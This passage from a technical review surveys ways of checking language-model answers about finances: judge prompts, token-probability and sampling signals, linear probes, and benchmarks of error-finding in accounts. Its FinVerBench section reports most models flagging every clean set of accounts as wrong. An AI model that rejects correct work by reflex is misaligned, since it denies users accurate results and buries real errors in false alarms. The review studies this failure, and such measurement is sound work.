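Aarnes and Setty also changed true claims to make them false. When they replaced a number with a random one of the same length, models caught the error 79–97% of the time. When they raised the number by 10% and wrote it in words, models caught it 56–86% of the time. At those rates, the best model would accept "nine hundred and ninety-three million dollars" as Acme's revenue in perhaps one case in seven, and the worst would accept it in more than four in ten. A program that converts the words to digits would catch this error every time if it had the right table cell.

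Two changes caused much larger failures. In a test of only 51 claims, models answered correctly 25–63% of the time when a minus sign was added in front of a percentage, often because they treated the sign as a typing error. When "#" symbols hid the number, as in "revenue was $### million", models correctly answered "false" at most 26% of the time, because they tended to fill in the number from the evidence.

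That last test is debatable because a claim with a hidden number is unverifiable rather than false, and the models had only two labels to choose from. Judges should have a third label for such cases, and a rule-based check can reject a claim with a missing number before a judge reads it.

Aarnes and Setty tried to fix these failures by adding an altered claim of each type to the prompt, with the correct label. It helped, but it also made the judges stricter with true claims:

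| Test | Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | Qwen3-32B | 16% | 68% |
| Minus sign added | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59% | 88% |
| True claim, unaltered | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72% | 63% |
| True claim, given as a range | Qwen3-32B | 62% | 44% |

In one case, the claim gave a figure of $330,000 and the evidence gave $300,000. The model treated the difference as minor and accepted the claim when the prompt had no examples, but rejected it when the examples were included. The examples had changed how large a difference the model accepted, although the prompt stated no tolerance. A checker can avoid this by having a program compare the figures within a stated tolerance and using the judge only for the rest of the sentence.

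### Sensitivity to instructions

Small changes in a prompt can affect a judge as much as changing the model. When Aarnes and Setty added two ordinary examples to the prompt, one true and one false, Llama 3.3 70B caught 46% of the wrong numbers written in words, down from 69%. Panda's prompt in *FinVerBench*, described earlier, led some models to flag nearly every correct statement.

Chen and colleagues improved their judge by rewriting its instructions. The original prompt required the judge to name a type of error, and the judge almost never used two of the nine types, probably because the prompt did not list them. The new prompt instructs the judge to first decide whether the answer is hallucinated, and to choose a type only if it is.

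Accuracy on the first decision rose from 80.2% to 95.6%, but accuracy is not very informative here because 89% of the test answers were wrong. The published counts imply that the share of errors missed fell from about 22% to about 4%, while the new version flagged fewer than one in ten correct answers.

The gain is probably smaller in real use, because Chen and colleagues wrote the new prompt after studying errors on the same test answers. The prompt also gives the judge the correct answer for comparison, while a checker in real use has only the evidence. The judge was much less reliable at naming the type of error, with 56.1% accuracy, so a system should not rely on that label to choose a repair.

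Asking for the verdict before the type is still an easy change to try. Such changes can reduce false alarms while increasing missed errors, or the reverse, so developers should measure both on labelled answers each time they edit the prompt or replace the model.

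## Reading uncertainty from the answering model

The checks described so far compare an answer with evidence. When a checker has no evidence, for example because the model answered from memory, it can look for signs that the model was unsure. The checker can use these signs to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but not to show that a claim is supported, because the signs all come from the model itself.

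| Signal | What the checker reads | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | how probable the model found each token it wrote | token probabilities | almost none |
| Self-rating | how probable the model finds "True" when asked about its answer | token probabilities | one more pass through the model |
| Sample agreement | how often repeated answers match the original | text only | several more answers |
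| Semantic entropy | how widely repeated answers differ in meaning | text only, in its simpler form | several more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Linear probe | the numbers the model computes internally | the model's internals | one small calculation, after training on labelled answers |

### Token probabilities and self-rating

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" is far more probable than "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, and whichever one the model writes is likely to be wrong. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two scores based on this idea:

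average score = mean of −ln p over the tokens in a sentence

maximum score = largest −ln p in the sentence

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, their average negative log probability is 0.29 and the maximum is 0.92. The maximum is better for detecting a single doubtful digit in an otherwise predictable sentence.

Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may split probability between "revenue rose" and "sales grew" even though both state the same fact. And a wrong figure can be highly probable. If the model has already written "361 ÷ 860 = 0.42" in its working, it is likely to write "42.0%" next, even though 860 is the wrong revenue.

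Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and using another model's probabilities instead works badly. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's probabilities to judge sentences written by GPT-3, the average score was barely better than chance.

Self-rating, a method from 2022, shows the model its question and answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The checker then compares the probabilities of the two words:

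P(True) = p("True") ÷ (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. A checker without access to probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that knows a fact should give the same answer each time, while guesses should vary. Suppose a user asks for Acme's gross margin in 2025 and the model answers "42.0%". The checker asks the same question eight more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ:

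| Resampled answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "42.0%" | 3 |
| "42 percent" | 2 |
| "40.0%" | 2 |
| "66.6%" | 1 |

Agreement is the share of resamples that match the original answer:

agreement = matching resamples ÷ all resamples = 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625

For longer texts, SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the original answer with every resampled passage. An entailment classifier or a prompted model checks whether each passage contradicts or supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average over all passages.

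Semantic entropy measures the spread of the answers instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "42.0%" and "42 percent" belong together. They then calculate:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simpler version, P(group) is the group's share of the samples. The full version uses the token probabilities of the answers in each group. The Acme samples form three groups, with shares of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8:

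−(0.625 × ln 0.625 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.125 × ln 0.125) = 0.90

Entropy is 0 if all eight answers mean the same thing and 2.08 if they all differ. Without grouping, the two ways of writing 42% would count as different answers and raise the entropy to 1.32.

Agreement depends on which answer the user received, but entropy does not. If the original answer had been 66.6%, agreement would have fallen to 1/8, while entropy would have stayed at 0.90.

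The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and treated the model as uncertain, although both answers were acceptable.

Both methods beat the alternatives available at the time. Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, of which people judged 73% at least partly wrong. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where random ranking gets 73%. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4% with 20 resamples, compared with 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

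Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats. If all eight resamples had said 42.0%, agreement would be 1 and entropy 0, the scores that indicate the least uncertainty, even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed, and not mistakes that a model learned from training data or makes through faulty reasoning.

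### How the sampling methods have fared

These methods did less well in later tests, partly because earlier studies often graded answers badly. Many used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is longer or phrased differently. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) graded answers with a model judge instead. In one test, this change lowered the AUROC of a token-probability score from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy did better, averaging 0.760 on a Llama model and 0.712 on a Mistral model. But simple measures of answer length often did as well as more complex detectors.

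In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives average AUROCs on question answering for six of the detectors. The trained probe is SAPLMA, a method from 2023 that learns from labelled answers.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Token probability | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
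| Self-rating | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Trained probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy came last on three of the four models. This may be partly because Li, Fang and colleagues drew five samples per question, while Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and partly because some of the question sets were multiple choice, where grouping answers by meaning adds little. Token probabilities still beat both sampling methods on all four models and take much less computation, so they are worth trying first where a provider reveals them.

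Repeated errors are a bigger problem with stronger models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found only a weak link between agreement and correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. The link was weakest for an overconfident frontier model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 48% of that model's answers with agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong. Ding recommends treating agreement as a coarse signal of where to use more computation, not as a threshold for trusting an answer.

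*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work which found that agreement can be worse than chance at detecting errors when the only errors counted are repeated ones. This makes sense because these errors all have perfect agreement while some correct answers don't, so the errors look more likely to be correct.

### Linear probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a model with eight or nine billion parameters, each list has about 4,000 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers which patterns in these numbers go with correct ones.

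Wang, whose 2026 study of financial questions also supplied the number-matching formula described earlier, builds the probe in two steps. The program takes the activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averages them over the answer's tokens. It then calculates:

probe score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. For example, if there were only two activations, with h = (0.5, −1.0), w = (2.0, 1.0) and b = −0.4, the score would be σ(1.0 − 1.0 − 0.4), or 0.40.

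The model already computes these activations as it writes, so a trained probe adds almost no computation. By contrast, measuring sample agreement in Wang's study required generating eight extra answers.

### Confident errors on financial questions

Wang tested whether a probe can find the errors that sampling misses. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. Each question came with an excerpt from a company filing and required a numerical answer. Wang called an answer confident if all eight resamples agreed with it.

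On FinQA, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. In the table, "best output signal" means the better of token probability and self-rating.

| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 69.9% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| Confident wrong answers | 1,137 | 329 | 861 |
| Their share of all wrong answers | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| AUROC on all answers: agreement | 0.651 | 0.820 | 0.724 |
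| AUROC on all answers: probe | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| AUROC on confident answers: best output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC on confident answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

Agreement works unevenly because the models differ in how often they repeat the same wrong answer (third row). Llama usually varied its answer when it was wrong, so agreement beat the probe. Qwen repeated the same answer in 62% of its errors, and no threshold on agreement can separate those errors from its confident correct answers.

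Among confident answers, the probe outperformed the best output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 and a classifier trained on all the output signals together by 0.11 to 0.16.

The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker. The probe scored 0.68 to 0.71 on confident answers, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for the best output signal, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors. For two of the three models, the 95% interval for the probe's lead included zero. When the resamples disagreed, the probe's lead on FinQA shrank to 0.05 or 0.06, and on TAT-QA the classifier trained on output signals did better than the probe.

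Wang sorted the confident FinQA errors by type and measured how well each method separated them from confident correct answers. The ranges cover all three models, except in the last two rows, which leave out Llama because it had too few errors to score.

| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe AUROC | Combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
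| Missing or wrong input | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Wrong sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Wrong scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| No answer given | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe was best at spotting refusals, such as "the filing does not provide this figure", but the output signals caught those just as well. Its advantage over the output signals was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. Recomputation can catch these errors more reliably if a program has the formula and can find the inputs. The probe is therefore most useful when no formula is available.

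### What the probe may be picking up

A probe can score well by learning features of the test data that have little to do with what the model knows. To limit this, Wang trained each probe on four-fifths of the data and scored it on the rest, keeping all questions about the same filing on one side of the split. Splitting at random instead raised AUROC by up to 0.03, because the probe had already seen other questions about the same filing. As another control, Wang shuffled the correct and incorrect labels, and the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

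Grading errors, an estimated 4–6% of grades, don't seem to explain the result either. Removing refusals changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01, and counting answers with doubtful units as errors left its lead on FinQA the same or larger.

In the most revealing control, Wang trained a probe on activations from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters. The probe still scored 0.625, because even random activations reflect which words and numbers are in the text. Wang therefore uses about 0.63 as the baseline instead of 0.5. With the trained models, the probe scored 0.77 on Qwen's confident answers, 0.14 above this baseline, and 0.70 on Llama's, only 0.07 above it. These differences are rough because the control used only 800 questions, did not group them by document, and covered all answers rather than only confident ones.

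Much of the signal also exists before the model writes anything. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers. It can only respond to the question and the filing, so it may be detecting the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. The probe is still useful for deciding what to review, but it is little help in judging which of two answers to the same question is right.

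A simple text classifier might therefore recover part of the probe's advantage. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline that combined the text of the question and answer with token probabilities and agreement between samples. Adding activations to this baseline raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on identifiers could not have been much larger, because for one model the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

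In Wang's FinQA test, adding the probe to the combined output signals raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09, but that baseline did not include the text. Before adopting a probe, it makes sense to train a lightweight classifier on the question and answer and check how much the activations add to it.

Flawed benchmarks can make probes look even better. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a program comparing only the wording of answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test set. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

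### Larger models and new questions

Wang tested no model above nine billion parameters, but others have tried probes on larger ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.89 on long answers, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and two kinds of probe averaged 0.88 on a mixed set of questions called HaluBench. The wording comparison scored 0.77 on that set, so reading activations improved the score by about 0.11.

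Results conflict on how well probes detect errors in answers based on retrieved documents. On RAGTruth, the collection of labelled answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes were no better than chance, while SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 in tests by Li, Fang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Li, Fang and colleagues had each model write its own answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu appear to have used the answers already in the collection. A model's activations may reveal little about an error that a different model made.

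Probes also lose accuracy on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. A company would therefore need labelled answers for each task, and should retest the probe whenever the questions change. It would also need a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations.

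Better training labels may reduce the loss. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Each answer, right or wrong, appeared equally often with both words, so the probe could not succeed by learning that, say, long answers tend to be wrong.

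The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others. The new probes scored 0.57 to 0.74 and beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons. The two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, which may account for some of the difference. The models had only two or three billion parameters. The lower scores are too weak for much practical use.

### Choosing which answers to review

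None of these scores is accurate enough to accept or reject an answer automatically, but they can help people decide where to look first. Wang ranked the FinQA answers by each signal and counted how many errors a reviewer would find by checking the most suspicious 20%:

| Errors found by checking 20% of answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
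| Self-rating | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |

About 301 of every 1,000 answers from Qwen are wrong. A reviewer who checks the 200 that the probe ranks as most suspicious would find about 135 of the errors, or about two in every three checks. The other 166 errors would remain among the 800 unchecked answers, so about one in five of those answers would be wrong. Reviewing 30% of the answers would find 58% of the errors.

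The probe did not help with Llama, whose output signals were already informative, but it did find 26% of that model's confident errors, compared with 11% for the combined output signals. A team could therefore measure how often its model repeats its mistakes before building a probe.

Teams that use a commercial model through an online service usually can't read its activations, but they can still use repeated sampling, and token probabilities or P(True) if the provider reveals them. Wang switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode and tested only numerical answers, so the figures may not hold for models that reason at length or for written explanations.

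## Why finding an error can be harder than giving the right answer

Many people expect checking an answer to be easier than producing it, as it is with factoring. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication.

Checking a financial claim is sometimes no harder than producing it. To test the claim about Acme's gross margin, a checker does the same single division that the answering model had to do. But a user may also hand over a full set of accounts and ask whether anything in them is wrong. Language models have done much worse at this, and many report errors in accounts that have none.

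### When checking should be no harder

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model finds it 90% of the time. The model can check someone else's answer by solving the question from scratch and accepting the answer only if it matches its own. It will then accept a right answer 90% of the time and reject a wrong one at least 90% of the time, because a wrong answer can't match the model's own when the model is right. On questions like this, checking can be at least as accurate as answering.

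The method is limited by the model's ability to solve the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that tasks that are easy to solve also tend to be easy to check, and that mathematics and logic are easier to check than factual recall. A model that can't recall when a company was founded can't check the date from memory either. In the same study, models gained less from checking their own answers, or those of closely related models, than from checking answers by models from another family.

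*Variation in Verification* (2025) examines the same question with 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks. The models confirmed correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and they caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. A checker that works well may therefore miss a larger share of errors after its user upgrades the answering model.

Checking can also mean choosing the best of several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt by the systems on the public leaderboard succeeded, so a perfect checker could solve nearly the whole benchmark by choosing among those attempts. Ordinary model judges fell short of this, partly because their scores were so coarse that competing attempts tied 27% of the time.

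### What an open-ended check adds

A request to find any error in Acme's accounts does not name a figure or a formula, so the checker has to choose which relationships to test. When two figures disagree, it has to decide whether the cause is an error, rounding or a line that the table leaves out. If it finds no error, it has to say that the accounts are correct.

Confirming that an account is correct is harder than it sounds, because one broken relationship is enough to prove an error, so the account must pass every test. Suppose a checker tests 30 relationships in each correct account and wrongly objects to each one 2% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 45% of correct accounts (1 − 0.98³⁰).

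Finding errors is still demanding when the model is given the rules to check. In one part of *FinRule-Bench* (2026), a model receives a financial table and a set of accounting rules. It must decide whether the table breaks any of them and, if so, list every rule that each record breaks. An answer counts as correct only if the decision and all the lists are right. With five rules, each record has 32 possible lists (2⁵), including the empty one.

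### FinVerBench with fixed rules

*FinVerBench*, which Panda released in May 2026, tests open-ended checking on the accounts of 43 companies. Most of the altered figures differ from the originals by 0.5% to 20%, and the errors fall into four types. The last column shows how many of each type the program with 15 exact rules caught at its strictest setting.

| Type of error | What Panda changed | Items | Caught |
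|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a component or subtotal on the balance sheet | 516 | 31% |
| Cross-statement | net income or closing cash, so that two statements disagree | 738 | 100% |
| Year-over-year | a figure from the previous year, or one year's figure in a stated change | 516 | 14% |
| Magnitude | any visible figure, by 0.5% to 25% | 172 | 32% |

Together, these rates give the overall recall of 52.8% reported earlier. The program was certain to raise no false alarms on the clean data, because Panda used only relationships that the data satisfied by construction. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same rules would raise false alarms on other companies' accounts.

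Recall depended heavily on the tolerance. At its strictest setting, the program flagged differences above 0.01%. Recall fell to 38.6% with a tolerance of 1% and to 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

The version with 30 rules had 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate. A checker that understands accounting could in principle do better than both versions by recognizing which mismatches are harmless. Panda designed the benchmark to test whether language models can do this.

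### FinVerBench with language models

The language models worked on the smaller set of 105 items, 43 of them clean. Each model received the three main financial statements along with the checklist. The fourteen complete runs gave these results:

| Checker | Altered statements flagged | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
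| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (each) | 100% | 100% |

Each of the seven models in the last row gave every item the same verdict, so its verdicts did not help distinguish altered statements from clean ones. Llama 4 Scout was little better, since it flagged clean statements almost as often as altered ones.

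Newer models did not do better. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything. Anyone who uses a model to check accounts should therefore retest it after each upgrade.

Cisco's accounts show how correct arithmetic can lead to a wrong verdict. GPT-4.1 received a clean version of them and added up three lines from the balance sheet:

cash + money owed by customers + inventory = $18.2 billion

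Cisco's simplified balance sheet gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported an error because the listed items added up to $16.8 billion less than that. But the difference consisted of current assets that the simplified statement left out, such as prepaid expenses.

The three lines could have supported a weaker test. These assets are not normally negative, so the visible lines should not add up to more than the total. A sum of $36 billion would have pointed to an error, but $18.2 billion is unsurprising for an incomplete list.

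Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had noticed a real but harmless difference between the visible figures. GPT-4.1 passed only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to roughly add up. It described Berkshire's statements as "internally consistent within the level of detail given", a qualification that would have been just as appropriate for the other 41 companies.

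### How far the FinVerBench result goes

The prompt encouraged these false alarms. Its checklist includes the question "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR means accounts receivable, the money customers owe. Cisco's accounts failed this test. Another question is whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which is false for any company with goodwill or long-term investments. The prompt did tell models to flag only genuine errors and ignore small rounding differences, but it did not warn them about missing lines.

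Panda also wrote a version with that warning, which tells the model not to assume that the visible lines make up the whole of a subtotal. The paper gives no results for this version, so readers cannot tell how many of the false alarms came from the checklist and how many from the models' own judgement.

MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement with two other prompts that had no checklist. This is weak evidence, because in the main test Panda's program could not find a properly formatted verdict in 73 of the model's 108 responses and had to infer the verdict from keywords.

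The GPT-5 models were also instructed not to use tools. Panda argues that a calculator would not have helped, because the arithmetic was already right. That seems correct, but a tool that opened the full filing could have shown GPT-4.1 the missing $16.8 billion.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly an artefact of how Panda created the errors. Raising a figure of $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of Claude's explanations mentioned the odd decimals. Panda also tested the models with the altered figures rounded to match the rest of the statement, which is a better guide to real use. Claude's recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, still with no false alarms, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 93.5% to 83.9%.

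Real misstatements may be harder to find than the errors Panda introduced. Panda changed one figure at random, which usually breaks some relationship between the figures. Someone who inflates revenue on purpose can adjust the costs to keep the margins plausible.

The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their developers have since released much stronger ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the false positive rates for these may be very different.

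Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43 clean statements in FinVerBench, but it did better when answering questions about financial documents. Sporer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on questions about international annual reports, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 88.4% correct. This comparison is indirect, because the documents, tasks and prompts were all different. FinVerBench itself does not show that checking is harder than answering, because Panda did not ask the models to answer questions about the same accounts.

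### Solving and checking the same problems

A proper comparison of solving problems and checking solutions has to use the same problems for both. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, does this for multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and multi-step problems. Models from several families were often less accurate at judging a proposed solution than at solving the problem themselves.

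The paper offers three observations to explain the gap:

- Models were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.
- They missed small, local errors in solutions that were otherwise right.
- They judged more accurately when the prompt gave explicit criteria.

When a question has a single right answer, a model could in principle avoid this gap by solving the question itself and comparing answers. Evidently, the models either did not do this reliably or were influenced by the proposed solution. A simple precaution is to have the checker work out its own answer before it sees the one it must judge.

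The first observation is the opposite of the FinVerBench result, where most models rejected correct accounts. So models do not have a fixed tendency to be too strict or too lenient. The difference probably comes from the task, because a worked solution leads the reader towards its conclusion, while Panda's checklist gave the models equations that real accounts often don't satisfy. FinVerBench also qualifies the third observation, since explicit criteria help only if they are correct.

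Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made a similar comparison with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. They started with mathematics problems and correct solutions, then damaged the reasoning but kept the right final answer. They did this in four ways:

- removing a fact from the question that the solution needs
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
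- replacing the reasoning with a circular argument

Nine models and 195 people solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 meant the solution had no flaws, and any lower grade counted as a rejection.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept a correct solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Reject a wrong answer with flawed reasoning | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
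| Reject a right answer with flawed reasoning | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well at everything except the last task. On that task, OpenAI's o1 had the oldest and lowest result, 25.2%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%. People were only about six percentage points worse at this task than at solving problems. The human and model scores are not directly comparable, because people worked only on school-level problems while the models also had harder ones.

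These results support a much narrower claim, that the models had difficulty noticing bad reasoning when the final answer was right. When the final answer was wrong, every model rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions, so judging the answer itself was no harder than solving the problem.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards confirming the answer. The models' written reasoning often showed a model solving the problem first, seeing that its answer matched the given one, and then overlooking or excusing the flaws. They tested this explanation on smaller and mid-sized open models by replacing the internal activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one. Many verdicts then changed, which suggests that the answer influences how a model judges the reasoning.

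Some of the "flaws" are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution contains an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and an assertion that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a mistake. But the solution also includes the statement that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which a lenient teacher might accept as a check of the answer. People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, perhaps because readers disagree about how much a solution can leave out. The models' prompt did list such gaps as flaws, though, so their low scores still show that they failed to follow the grading rules.

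The same weakness could affect a financial checker. Suppose a model writes that Acme's gross margin was 40.0%, "calculated as gross profit divided by cost of sales". The figure is right, but the formula is wrong and would give 66.6%. A checker that recomputes the margin will confirm 40.0% and may accept the explanation too. A reader who uses that formula for another company will get a wrong result. The checker should treat the formula as a separate claim.

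A model may also recognise that a solution is wrong without being able to identify the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge long solutions and identify the error in the flawed ones. On difficult science questions, the best model found the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions, while OpenAI's o3 found it in 78.5% when it could also see a correct solution. The margins of error overlap, but the difference suggests that models miss some errors because they have no correct version to compare with, as is often the case when checking company accounts.

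Their hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a computer program worked but gave the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of cases, and human experts in 26.4%. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a right conclusion makes bad reasoning harder to notice. The experts may also have scored low because there was often more than one fair way to describe the problem.

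### Searching financial documents for errors

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended search on longer documents. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, contains 973 mostly Chinese-language documents, such as research reports, contracts and tender notices. GPT-4o inserted errors into them, and five financial experts reviewed the results, leaving 4,123 errors of 15 types. A model had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

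GPT-4o had the best overall F1 on the main set, at 48.3%. Its results varied greatly by type:

| Type of error | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | a building project planned to take "180 hours" instead of 180 days | 73.9% | 90.0% |
| Impossible date | "April 31" | 43.0% | 90.7% |
| Conflicting figures | a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 9.5% | 60.0% |
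| Wrong calculation | three parts that do not add up to the stated total | 6.3% | 22.2% |

A reader can spot an impossible date from one sentence, but to find a wrong calculation, a model has to identify which figures belong together and then check them. One report, for example, gives total demand for hip implants as 285,995 units and lists three parts of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. The last part should be 10,428. A program written to check that these parts add up to the total will catch the error. GPT-4o had no such guidance, and only about one in sixteen of its reports of a calculation error was right.

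The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a model finds the right sentence but names the wrong type of error, its answer counts as wrong. The original documents may also have contained mistakes that nobody labelled. But GPT-4o wrote the errors and helped filter them, which may have raised its score.

People found the task hard too. Two second-year finance students checked 100 of the documents. Their precision was 83–85% across the three broad groups of errors, but they found only 44–61% of the errors. GPT-4o found more errors than the students in every group but also raised far more false alarms. A team could therefore use a model to flag possible errors and have a person confirm them, if that person has time to check the false alarms.

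Reasoning before answering raised the F1 of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 27.2% to 43.2%. Models did worse on longer documents. The best F1 was 58–60% on short research reports, but only 14.8% on prospectuses for share listings and 9.5% on those for bonds. Some of that drop may come from the kinds of error in each type of document rather than their length.

These models are old, and most are small. The most recent is GPT-5, which He and colleagues tested on only 56 English documents with 198 errors. It found half of the errors, and 57.3% of its reports were right.

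Errors in real filings give a similar picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FINAUDITING*, built 1,102 test items from mistakes that companies had made in their XBRL tagging. The items average about 34,000 tokens and fall into three tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find wrong tags | part of a filing and a question about it | 12.4% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Name the fault between two tags | the two tags and three possible faults | 91.8% (GPT-4o) |
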